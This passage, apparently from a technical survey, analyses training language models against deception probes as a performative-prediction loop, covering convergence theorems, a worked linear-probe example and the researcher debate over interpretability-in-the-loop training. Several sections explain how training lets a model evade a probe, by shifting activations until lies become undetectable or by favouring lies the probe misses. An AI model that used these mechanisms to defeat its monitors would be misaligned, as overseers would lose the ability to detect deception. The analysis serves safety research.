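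This is stricter than the condition for full refits. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the largest permitted step, η = 2/3, requires ε below 0.11. With η = 0.1 the limit is about 0.26, so our ε of 0.2 qualifies, but matching 8 full refits is then guaranteed only after 456 steps. Farina and Perdomo later closed much of this gap, reporting that gradient descent on single samples converges whenever εβ/γ is below 1, although more slowly than refitting.

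Updating the probe by gradient steps also doesn't reduce the language-model training the theorem requires, because each step needs data from a model that has fully responded to the latest probe. If the developer updates the probe every few steps of language-model training, the model is still responding to earlier probes, and the loop is closer to the case with memory.

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the whole distribution D(θ). In practice the developer has only a sample, so the refitted probe is slightly off. Theorem 3.10 shows that if ε is below γ/(2β), half the earlier threshold, refitting still gets within a distance δ of the stable point with high probability. The probe may then keep moving within that region, so the developer shouldn't expect the weights to stop changing completely.

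The number of samples needed in each round grows in proportion to

(1/(εδ))^m

times a logarithmic term, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, every extra dimension multiplies the requirement by 10. For a credit file with ten features and a label, that gives 10¹¹ before constants. For 4,000 activations and a label it gives 10⁴⁰⁰¹, which is no use to anyone.

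The requirement is this large because the proof only works if the sample is close to the entire distribution in earth mover's distance, so the samples have to fill the space. Fitting a probe takes far fewer samples, since only the average gradient has to be right. Wehner and Fritz fitted theirs on 500 examples. Farina and Perdomo's 2026 method achieves a weaker kind of stability, which allows a mixture of several predictors. For a strongly convex loss, the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to d/a, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted excess loss. With d = 4,000 and a = 0.01, that is about 400,000 samples, before constants and logarithms.

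### Sensitivity to predictions

Two different sets of weights can give almost the same predictions, especially in a neural network, where training can rearrange the weights without changing the output much. If the model affects the data only through its predictions, it makes little sense to measure the data's sensitivity by the distance between weights. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so Theorem 3.5 doesn't apply.

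Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore defined everything in terms of the prediction function f. Their sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε · ‖f − f′‖²

The right side is the average squared difference between the two functions' predictions on the original data. The left side is the *χ² divergence*, which is the average squared relative change in the data points' probabilities. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the prediction, and its slope with respect to the prediction must never exceed a number M. The squared error ½(f − y)² meets both requirements with γ = 1 and M = 1 if predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1. A constant C limits how much the average squared difference on the original data can exceed the same average on any data the loop produces.

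Refitting then converges to a unique stable classifier if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

and if the class of predictors is convex, meaning that the average of any two predictors is also in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form such a class, and neither do logistic probes. For them Mofakhami and colleagues proved something weaker. With squared error, and if 2√(Cε) · M/γ is below 1, the predictions reach a neighborhood of the ideal stable predictor. The size of this neighborhood depends on how closely the network can approximate the best possible prediction in each round. (The proof also needs a limit on the ratio of averages in the other direction.)

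The theory was tested on credit data with a small two-layer network. In the simulation, a rejected applicant replaces their easily changed features with another applicant's. A parameter δ sets the minimum chance of rejection, and predictions affect the data less as δ rises. The theory guarantees that the network settles near a stable point when δ is above 0.67. Four values were tested. The guarantee covers 0.7 and 0.9, and the results at those values agreed with it. It doesn't cover 0.1 and 0.4, where the theory leaves open whether the network settles.

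The χ² divergence is essential. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that with the earth mover's distance in its place, refitting can alternate forever even when ε is tiny. In their counterexample each refit amounts to

new a = 3.75 / old a

so a start at 1.5 gives 2.5, then 1.5, then 2.5 again.

This affects the choice of activations for the probe. The χ² divergence is infinite if one distribution contains points that the other never produces. When training changes a model's weights, the same text generally gives slightly different activations, so data from two trained models may have no points in common, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. If a fixed copy of the starting model reads the text instead, each text always gives the same activations. The data from two trained models then differ only in how often each text appears, and the divergence can be finite. This is an inference from the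 definitions, since Mofakhami and colleagues studied loan applicants.

With a fixed copy, we can also roughly estimate ε. Suppose the reward is minus the probe's score f, the KL penalty has weight λ, and training finds the exact maximum. The probability of each answer x is then proportional to π₀(x) · exp(−f(x)/λ). If the scores change by a small amount g(x), the log-probability of each answer changes by about −g(x)/λ plus a constant. The χ² divergence is then about the variance of g divided by λ², so ε is about 1/λ². If C is close to 1, the condition for squared error becomes roughly λ > 1 for a convex class of predictors and λ > 2 for the neural-network version. With λ = 0.1, the factor that should be below 1 is about 10. Real training doesn't find the exact maximum, and the approximation holds only for small changes, but the estimate suggests that the guarantee requires a fairly strong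 KL penalty.

### Fitting on earlier rounds

Refitting usually uses data from the latest model only, but the developer could also keep the older data. Khorsandi and colleagues studied this option under nearly the same assumptions as Mofakhami and colleagues. They measured the difference between predictions on the data that the current predictor produces, which removes C from the condition. Refitting on the last round alone then converges if √ε · M/γ is below 1, and fails on some problems if it is above 1.

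They then fitted each new predictor on an equal mix of the last two rounds, and proved convergence for

√ε · M/γ < 2/√3 ≈ 1.155

The proof requires a convex class of predictors and a stricter sensitivity condition, which replaces ε with ε/C and uses the original data as the reference, so the comparison with ordinary refitting is fair only when C is close to 1. Convergence is also proven for averages over more rounds, but two rounds gave the best threshold.

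Including old data in each refit can help the fits converge. Suppose the feedback is self-defeating, and each refit with a squared loss gives 1 − 1.2 × old θ. Starting from 0, the fits are 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep growing. If each refit instead weights the last two rounds equally, it gives 1 minus 1.2 times the average of the last two values. The fits are then 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51 and 0.30, and they converge to the stable point, about 0.45, because averaging cancels part of each swing. With self-fulfilling feedback, 1 + 1.2 × old θ, there are no swings to cancel, so the fits grow with or without old data. Training a model for low deception scores is self-defeating, so old data may help there too.

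In a credit simulation, Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much the loss changed when the data responded to each new predictor. Training on data from two rounds instead of one cut this change almost in half, particularly in the early rounds, and adding more rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. Under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a factor below εβ/(2γ), so a factor of 0.9 could at best become 0.45.

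Fitting on all past rounds can make the estimates converge even when the loop has no stable point. In the example of the developer with the on-off penalty, this rule gives estimates of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which approach one half. Farina and Perdomo's theorem about averages over many rounds covers this case, because no fixed estimate would have had a much lower loss over the whole sequence. But in each round the model lies either always or never, so an estimate of one half is wrong every time.

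Farina and Perdomo's 2026 method finds a stable mixture of predictors for any distribution map if the loss is convex. If εβ/γ is also at most 1, the average of the predictors in the mixture is itself a stable predictor. The method needs about d · log(1/a) deployments, so a probe with 1,000 weights would require training thousands of language models. Farina and Perdomo proved that when a is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

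A developer can also weaken the feedback by mixing in data that don't respond to the probe. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected by the predictor, the condition relaxes to

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

If half the examples in each refit are stored activations from the starting model, the loop can be twice as sensitive and still converge. The drawback is that the probe is then fitted partly to the starting model rather than the current one.

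### The constants for a logistic probe

Developers can choose γ. The logarithmic loss of a logistic probe is convex but not strongly convex, and with 500 examples and several thousand activations, some probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly. Its loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no best fit for the theory to follow. *L2 regularization* fixes this by adding a penalty on large weights:

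average logarithmic loss + (γ/2) · ‖θ‖²

The combined loss is strongly convex with constant γ, the strength of the penalty.

β depends on the size of the activation vectors. If 4,000 activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, a typical vector has length √4,000, or about 63. Changing one answer's label from honest to deceptive, a move of 1 in the label, changes the gradient by the length of that answer's vector, so β is at least about 63. With γ = 1, ε would have to be below 0.016. Perdomo and colleagues' original definition of smoothness is stricter. It includes a term of a quarter of the average squared length, which is 1,000 here, so their version would require ε below 0.001.

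Increasing γ raises the threshold without changing the β for changes in the data, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data. So if ε is finite and activations and weights are bounded, a strong enough penalty always makes refitting converge. But it also pulls the weights toward zero, and in the limit the probe is stable because it ignores the activations and gives every answer a score of 0.5. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues showed that if ε is below 1 and the weights are bounded, a penalty chosen to balance these effects leads to a stable point whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε).

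### Estimating the sensitivity

No one appears to have measured ε for a language model trained against a probe. A developer could estimate it as follows:

1. train the starting model against probe θ, with several random seeds;
2. change the probe slightly to θ′ and train the same starting model again, with the same recipe;
3. ask all the trained models the same questions, and record activations and labels;
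4. divide the distance between the two sets of data by ‖θ − θ′‖.

The earth mover's distance is hard to estimate with thousands of dimensions, for the same reason that Theorem 3.10 needs so many samples, but it is at least the distance between the two average data points and at most the average distance between answers to the same question. Suppose the probes differ by 0.1, the average data points by 0.03, and answers to the same question by 0.08 on average. Then the ratio for these two probes is between 0.3 and 0.8. If γ/β is 0.5, we can't tell from this range whether the condition holds. The developer also has to compare models trained against the same probe with different seeds, because part of the distance is random variation between runs.

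Measuring the factor directly is simpler than working it out from the three constants. The developer refits a probe on each of the two sets of data and divides the distance between the refitted probes by the distance between the original ones. If two probes 0.1 apart lead to refitted probes 0.04 apart, the factor for that pair is 0.4. A developer who has already run a few rounds can instead divide the size of each change by the size of the one before it. In the coin example, the changes are 0.1, 0.03 and 0.009, which gives 0.3 each time.

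Such a measurement doesn't guarantee anything about the whole loop, because ε is the largest ratio over all pairs of probes and the developer has tried only a few. In the on-off penalty example, estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 both leave the penalty off and produce identical models, so the measured sensitivity is zero even though the loop alternates forever. Estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 would have given a ratio of 50. Similarly, a model may respond smoothly to small changes in a probe until one change makes evasive answers advantageous. A probe also has thousands of weights, and a change in one random direction may miss the direction to which training is most sensitive. If each round continues from the last checkpoint, a measurement after one round may also be too low, as in the example with memory.

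More trials can help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a procedure in which the developer deploys a range of predictors, fits a mathematical model of the distribution map to the results, and uses it to predict the effect of new predictors. The predictions can be wrong if there are too few trials or the fitted model has the wrong form. Other algorithms, such as those in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024), don't require knowing ε in advance. But they are designed to find the performative optimum, and their performance guarantees still assume that the map has limited sensitivity.

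A local estimate is most useful once the probe has nearly stopped changing. If the factor is below 1 in every direction around a stable point, refitting brings the probe back to that point after a small disturbance. If even one pair of probes has a factor above 1, by more than random variation explains, then refitting doesn't shrink all distances, and the contraction theorem can't guarantee that this loop will settle.

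## A worked example with a linear probe

A model small enough to work by hand can show how a refitting loop settles, oscillates, or wears away its own signal. The example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The probe and the push

Suppose a language model gives honest and deceptive answers equally often, and the probe reads a single activation, h. On honest answers, h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. On deceptive answers, the curve has the same shape, but its mean is d, the gap, which starts at 2.

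The probe gives each answer the score θh + b. The developer fits θ and b by *least squares*, minimizing the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. The best slope θ is the covariance of h with the label, divided by the variance of h. The covariance is d/4. The variance is 1 + d²/4, because the spread within each kind of answer contributes 1 and the gap between the means contributes d²/4. So

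θ = (d/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d / (4 + d²)

With d = 2 the slope is 0.25. The intercept b then puts the score of 0.5 halfway between the two means.

AUROC also depends only on the gap. If we pick a deceptive and an honest answer at random, the difference between their activations has mean d and variance 2, so the deceptive one is higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is the equal-variance case of a formula in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018). The starting gap of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

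The developer now trains the model to lower the score of its deceptive answers, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. If m is the new mean of h on deceptive answers, training minimizes

θm + (m − 2)²/(2r)

and the minimum is at m = 2 − rθ. Honest answers stay where they are. A larger r makes change cheaper, so it corresponds to a weaker anchor.

### Restarting from the original model

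If every round starts again from the original model, the gap in the next round is

next d = 2 − r · d/(4 + d²)

The table shows the gap for three values of r, along with the AUROC of a probe refitted on that round's model.

| Round | d (r = 1) | AUROC | d (r = 4) | AUROC | d (r = 8) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.92 | 2.000 | 0.92 | 2.000 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.750 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 0.76 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
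| 2 | 1.752 | 0.89 | 1.200 | 0.80 | 2.000 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.752 | 0.89 | 1.118 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.752 | 0.89 | 1.148 | 0.79 | 2.000 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.752 | 0.89 | 1.136 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| Stable point | 1.752 | 0.89 | 1.140 | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.70 |

With r = 1, the loop settles almost at once and the probe gets only slightly worse. With r = 4, it settles after a few swings, but the probe gets much worse. AUROC understates the damage for a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the original probe detects 37% of deceptive ones, while the settled probe detects 28% with r = 1 and only 12% with r = 4. So a loop can converge quickly to a probe that is of little use as an alarm, even though no other probe on this activation would rank the answers better.

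With r = 4, a probe with a smaller slope would have done better than the stable one. The stable slope is 0.215, with an average squared error of 0.189. A slope of 0.153 causes a smaller shift, which leaves a gap of 1.39, an AUROC of 0.84 and an error of 0.179. This slope is the performative optimum, but refitting moves away from it, as in the coin example. The difference in error is small here, but it can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk.

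With r = 8 the loop never settles. The first probe has slope 0.25, so training moves the deceptive answers by 8 × 0.25 = 2, and they coincide with the honest ones. The refitted probe then has slope 0 and gives every answer a score of 0.5. Training the original model against that probe changes nothing, so the gap is 2 again and the cycle repeats.

The AUROC of 0.92 in the even rounds is for a probe that no model has yet been trained against. Once a model is trained against this probe, the probe's AUROC on that model is 0.50. The probe with slope 0 also has an AUROC of 0.50 on the model trained against it, even though that model is easy to read, so neither probe works on the model trained against it.

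### Which stable points attract the loop

For r = 8, a stable point exists at a gap of 0.722 and a slope of 0.160. A developer who started very close to it, with a slope of 0.156, would see gaps of 0.75, 0.68, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.82. After about 15 rounds, the gap would again alternate between roughly 2 and 0.

To see why, we can ask what one round does to a small deviation from the stable point. It multiplies the deviation by the derivative of the next gap with respect to the current one:

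−r · (4 − d²)/(4 + d²)²

The minus sign means that a gap above the stable value leads to one below it, which is the back-and-forth pattern of self-defeating feedback. Deviations shrink if the size of this number is below 1, so the loop settles when

r · (4 − d²) < (4 + d²)²

with d at its stable value. The left side divided by the right is 0.02 for r = 1, 0.38 for r = 4 and 1.36 for r = 8. (The general convergence theorem gives no guarantee here, because squared error on a single data point is not strongly convex in θ and b together.)

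The border between settling and alternating is where the two sides are equal. Combining that equation with the one for the stable point gives d = 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.83 and r = 16(√2 − 1) ≈ 6.63. The AUROC there is 0.72, so in this example ordinary refitting from the original model either settles at an AUROC above 0.72 or doesn't settle.

Convergence slows as r approaches the border. Near the stable point, each round with r = 6 removes only about 16% of the remaining distance, so reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 27 rounds. With r = 4, it takes about five.

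Just past the border, the swings are smaller than in the table. With r = 7, the gap eventually alternates between 1.39 and 0.36. Above r = 8, training pushes the deceptive answers past the honest ones, and the refitted slope becomes negative. The next training run, which again starts from the original model, therefore pushes them upward. With r = 10, the gap alternates between −0.35 and 2.85, so in every second round the deceptive answers are easier to detect than in the original model.

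A similar alternation appears in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), where some people respond to a classifier and others don't, and repeated refitting moves the decision threshold between two values. That setting has no stable point, whereas the probe example has one that refitting moves away from.

Keeping old data stops the alternation at r = 8. If the developer refits on an equal mix of the last two rounds, the gaps after the first training are 0, 0.86, 1.25, 0.38, 0.71 and 1.00, and gradually approach 0.722. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that mixing rounds leaves the set of stable points unchanged. The developer therefore reaches the stable probe, but its AUROC is still 0.70. To raise it, the developer would have to strengthen the anchor or use a gentler probe.

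### Continuing from the last checkpoint

So far the cost of change has been measured from the original model. Suppose instead that each round continues from the last checkpoint and also uses that checkpoint as the reference. Training then minimizes θm + (m − d)²/(2r), and the rule becomes

next d = d − r · d/(4 + d²)

With r = 1, the strongest anchor in the table, the gap falls from 2 to 1.75, 1.50, 1.26, 1.04 and 0.83 over the first five rounds, and AUROC is 0.72 after the fifth. After ten rounds the gap is 0.22 and AUROC is 0.56. After twenty rounds the gap is 0.01.

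The loop now converges to a gap of 0 and a slope of 0 for any value of r, because the gap stays the same only when rθ = 0. The anchor affects only the speed. The gap takes about 110 rounds to fall to 0.2 with r = 0.1, and about 10 with r = 1. With r = 8, it reaches 0 in the first round and stays there, because the loop never returns to the original model, which would restore the gap.

At that point the probe gives every answer a score of 0.5. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that when two classes have the same average activations, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, and that the converse also holds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear probe fitted optimally to such data with a strictly convex loss has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data. The probe is stable under refitting, and its scores accurately reflect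 its uncertainty, but it can't help anyone detect lies.

Brown and colleagues required the influence of the past to fade, but in this variant it doesn't. If the developer kept the first probe, with slope 0.25 and r = 1, each further round of training would lower the deceptive mean by another 0.25. The deceptive mean would pass the honest mean after eight rounds and keep falling. A developer who waited for the model to stop changing before refitting would therefore never refit. Refitting every round makes the loop settle, but only because each new probe is weaker than the last.

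The moving reference causes this, not the starting weights. If training continues from the last checkpoint but still penalizes distance from the original model, and runs to the minimum, the result is 2 − rθ as before. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually a fixed instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model while periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot to keep learning from stalling.

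With ordinary rewards, such resets worked better than gradually lowering the KL penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). But the paper also points out that if each stage of training reaches its optimum, resetting the reference gives stage i the same optimum as dividing the original penalty by i. Likewise, in our example with an unchanged probe, i rounds move the deceptive mean by i × rθ, the same distance as one round with an anchor i times weaker.

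A compromise is to place the reference partway between the original model and the last checkpoint. If it is three quarters of the way to the last checkpoint, the stable gap for r = 1 is about 1.14, the same as for r = 4 with restarts. So even a modest pull toward the original model keeps the gap from vanishing.

### A shift that all answers share

Training may also lower the score of every answer, honest or deceptive. Both means then move by −rθ and the gap between them stays at 2. The slope therefore stays at 0.25 and AUROC at 0.92, and only the intercept is wrong.

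With r = 8, both means fall by 2 and every score falls by 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the original probe caught 84% of deceptive answers and flagged 16% of honest ones. After training, the same probe and threshold catch only 16% of deceptive answers. Refitting leaves the slope unchanged, raises the intercept from 0.25 to 0.75, and brings the detection rate back to 84%. If the next round restarts from the original model, the same slope produces the same shift, so the loop has settled after one refit.

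If training continues from the last checkpoint instead, both means fall by another 2 and the intercept rises by 0.5 in every round. This loop never settles, but every refitted probe is as good as the original on the model it was fitted to. The loop with the vanishing gap settles on a useless probe, so a developer who checked only whether the parameters had stopped changing would prefer the wrong loop.

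*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports something close to a shared shift in a real model. Training against a fixed linear probe moved the activations on harmful and harmless completions in the same direction, until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. Linear probes fitted from scratch after training had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral 7B, the same as before, and 0.90 on Llama 3 8B, up from 0.89. Both groups may have moved because the training loss applied to the model's completions on both harmful and harmless prompts.

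### What the example leaves out

The largest omission in our example is that the model's deceptive behavior never changes. Half of its answers are lies in every round, whatever happens to the activation. The example therefore contains only evasion, which *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls *gaming*, and no *improvement*, which would make the true outcome better. With r = 8, training once lowers the average score of deceptive answers on the original probe from 0.75 to 0.25, the average for honest answers, so the model appears honest by those scores although it lies as often as before.

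Real training can change behavior too. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a continuously updated linear probe on Qwen3-14B, the model's honesty score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63. If the share of lies in our example fell from a half to a tenth while the gap stayed at 2, the least-squares slope would drop from 0.25 to 0.13, weakening the pressure on the remaining lies. AUROC would stay at 0.92 because it doesn't depend on the share of lies, so a developer would have to measure that share another way.

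The choice of least squares matters less. For the same two bell curves, a logistic probe without a penalty on its weights has slope d. If training lowers the input to σ, the next gap is 2 − rd with restarts. The gap settles at 2/(1 + r) when r is below 1 and alternates between 2 and 0 when r = 1. These values of r are smaller than with least squares because the logistic slope starts at 2 instead of 0.25. With a moving reference, the gap again shrinks to zero for any r below 1.

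We have also assumed unlimited data and perfect labels. With 500 labelled answers, a probe refitted at a gap of zero would typically have a slope of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. The gap would then fluctuate near zero.

Using a single activation is a much bigger simplification, because a real model has thousands and can represent deception along many directions. *Null It Out* (2020) describes how to deliberately remove a property from a set of activations by repeatedly fitting a linear classifier and deleting the direction it uses. One deletion is usually not enough, because a new classifier can often recover the property from the remaining directions. Our example has only one direction, so closing the gap along it makes the lies undetectable.

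In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, which a one-dimensional probe can't do. Fresh linear probes on the selected models still had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, within 0.01 of the values before training. These runs don't show the vanishing gap, but they lasted only 30 to 50 training steps. They also kept a KL penalty toward the original model, so they didn't test the variant in which the reference moves.

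## Choosing what is frozen and what the training signal may change

The deceptive answers in the worked example became hard to detect because training could move the one activation that the probe read. Three design choices can prevent this, or at least make it less likely. Developers choose whether the probe reads the model in training or a fixed copy of the starting model, whether training differentiates through the probe or uses its score only as a reward, and whether to keep the probe fixed or refit it.

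### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose training tries to lower the average deception score on a prompt x. Let π_ω(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights ω gives answer y, and let s_ω(x, y) be the probe's score for that answer. The average score is

J(ω) = Σ π_ω(y|x) · s_ω(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. By the product rule, its gradient is

∇J = Σ s_ω · ∇π_ω + Σ π_ω · ∇s_ω

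The first sum covers changes in what the model writes. The second covers changes in the score of a given text, which can come only from changes in the activations.

Suppose the model denies the incident to the finance chief 60% of the time, with a score of 0.9, and admits it 40% of the time, with a score of 0.2. The average score is 0.62. If training reduces the denials to 20%, the average falls to 0.34. If training instead leaves the answers unchanged but changes the activations so that denials also score 0.2, the average falls to 0.2. The second result has the better score, even though the model still lies 60% of the time.

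### What each choice removes

With a *frozen scorer*, the model in training writes an answer, a fixed copy of the starting model processes the same text, and a fixed probe reads the copy's activations. The score of a given text no longer depends on ω, so the second sum is zero and side effects of training can't change that score.

This requires the developer to keep a second model in memory and run an extra pass over every answer. A bigger drawback is that the score no longer describes the trained model's activations. In the app example, the copy can detect that the denial is false because the internal log is in the prompt. If the model had instead learned about the incident during training, the copy would have no information showing that the denial was false. A frozen scorer is in effect a text classifier with the starting model's knowledge, which goes out of date as training continues.

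A developer who wants to read the live model can still drop the second sum by using the score only as a reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO estimate the first sum from sampled answers, treating each score as a plain number and never computing ∇s_ω. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so comparing their rewards can favor one text over another, but not one set of activations over another for the same text. The update therefore has no term that favors shifts in the activations that fool the probe. The activations may still shift, because every update changes the weights that produce them, and this may make the probe less accurate.

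Differentiating through the probe adds that term, and a probe with many inputs is easy to fool in this way. Suppose a probe has 4,000 weights of size 0.05 and gives an answer a score of 0.73. Moving each activation by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the input to σ by 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2, and the score drops to 0.27. Differentiating gives a more detailed signal for each example, though, because a reward is only one number per answer. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to sometimes write an honest answer that can be reinforced. If the scorer is a frozen copy, the developer has to use a reward, because the ordinary gradient can't pass from the copy back through sampled words to the model that wrote them.

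Keeping the probe fixed removes the other half of the loop, in which the changed model changes the probe. The developer then trains against a single known target, so convergence isn't an issue. But a fixed probe isn't necessarily a stable point, and it may work badly on the model trained against it, as happened with harmful requests.

Refitting makes the probe accurate on the current model again, but it needs new labels and brings back the loop. Refitting takes less work with a frozen scorer, because the developer can keep all the old examples and add new ones where the probe failed. With a live model, the developer has to re-record the activations on the old examples at each refit.

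### The case against training on interpretability tools

Some researchers think none of these choices makes the practice safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly. He argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because penalizing the thoughts a detector flags makes a model's thoughts partly better and partly harder to detect.

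In 2025 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools that analyze that process. Developers need those tools to find out when a model misbehaves, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Even if the model becomes honest, the developer has lost an independent way to confirm it.

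*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training against an interpretability tool to natural selection. Training for capabilities produces bad behaviors, training against the tool removes the ones it detects, and further capabilities training produces more. After many rounds, the bad behaviors that remain may be the ones the tool misses. The post therefore proposes that companies evaluate the version of the model from before training against the tool, and publish that version alongside the new one.

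### Byrnes's reply and his correction

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz and agrees with them about language models. He thinks the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability becomes good enough that no problematic thoughts can escape detection, which he considers unlikely. But he argues that the human brain does something similar without the same obvious failure.

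Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something in the person's learned model of the world, much as a probe responds to activations. According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens. Desires assign a value to each thought or plan, and rewards adjust those values. The reward system reads the beliefs, but rewards don't directly change them. "The loop doesn't close," he writes, so no gradient directly undermines the readout.

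This design removes the second of the two sums. A frozen scorer also removes it, but more crudely, by preventing any learning in the representations it reads.

On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a footnote that qualifies the claim. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the system already has two plans for deceiving, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. No gradient creates the second plan or pushes the beliefs towards it. But if the system happens to try that plan, the reward makes it more likely next time. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn a partial reward, and the system could then improve on it step by step. This reinforcement comes from the first sum, which remains.

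This selection can have a large effect. Suppose a model lies in 500 of 1,000 answers, and a probe flags 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. The probe lets through 475 honest answers and 25 lies. If training removes the flagged answers and keeps the others in the same proportions, the model improves from lying in 50% of its answers to lying in 5%, but the probe misses all the remaining lies.

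Suppose users like good news, so a lie gets 0.3 more reward than an honest answer, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1. If training found the exact maximum, it would multiply the odds of the missed lies by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. Lies would then make up 51% of the answers, slightly more than at the start, and the probe would catch none of them. The probe and the activations it reads don't change in this example. The model was already telling some lies that the probe missed, as in Byrnes's footnote, and the extra reward made them common.

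Language models also lack the separation the reply depends on, because the same weights hold both what a model knows and what it tends to do. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested *gradient routing*, which would apply updates from the interpretability reward only to weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model worse. Byrnes doesn't claim that the brain-like design is safe. He notes that human social instincts look reliably kind in theory but often fail in practice, partly because people find indirect ways around them.

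### Disagreement over refitting

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on the practice without endorsing its use in frontier models. He argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behavior, and that some properties may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also argues that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so if a model can do well at its task by behaving as intended, a probe only has to be harder to break than the good behavior is to learn. In the calculation above, that condition fails once lies earn an extra 0.3.

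Nanda worries more about a probe refitted every 100 steps or so than about a frozen one. If a model evades a frozen probe, a new probe fitted after training may still be able to read it. Repeated refitting closes off each new direction in turn, which puts pressure on what he calls "the property of being probeable".

The one-activation example with a moving reference behaves as he fears. Refitting closes the gap between honest and deceptive activations, while a fixed probe pushes the deceptive ones past the honest ones, where a new probe could separate them again. The experiments with continuously updated probes on real models didn't show this effect, but they may have been too short for it to appear.

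One commenter on Nanda's post questioned the asymmetry, arguing that if a refitted linear probe can still read a representation after the model has moved it once, a refitted probe can probably read it after the next move too. The commenter proposed adding the accuracy of a constantly refitted probe to the training objective and differentiating through the fitting. Moving the activations would then bring no benefit, because the probe would be refitted to them. In performative prediction terms, this is deliberate steering towards a model that is easier to read. The commenter conceded that the model could still encode deception in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can read.

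Critics in the same discussion again argued for a held-out test. One said that if training against a probe makes bad behavior disappear, an obvious possibility is that the training has only made the internals harder to read. This critic expected AI companies to assume the best unless someone proved otherwise, and thought they should do the reverse. Nanda replied that "interpretability" covers many tools, and that damage to linear probes may leave others intact. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test. He listed two open questions: whether a new probe would still work after training against a frozen one, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. The next three experiments provide some evidence on both.

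### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a frozen scorer to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They started from Gemma-3-12B and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked the claims in the model's answers, and the researchers fitted probes to the results of these checks.

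One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe's score passes a threshold, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate context and can maintain, retract or correct it. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections, each with an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out examples.

The starting model also reads the text and judges whether the response is legible and whether it is on topic, and the reward is the probe's grade multiplied by these two judgments. A garbled correction therefore receives little reward even if the probe grades it highly. During the 360 steps of training, the grading probes read the starting model's activations.

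The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. A change in the model's own answers accounted for 10 points of that reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The other 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the later claims more accurate. The system also wrote 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim and used the grading probes to choose one.

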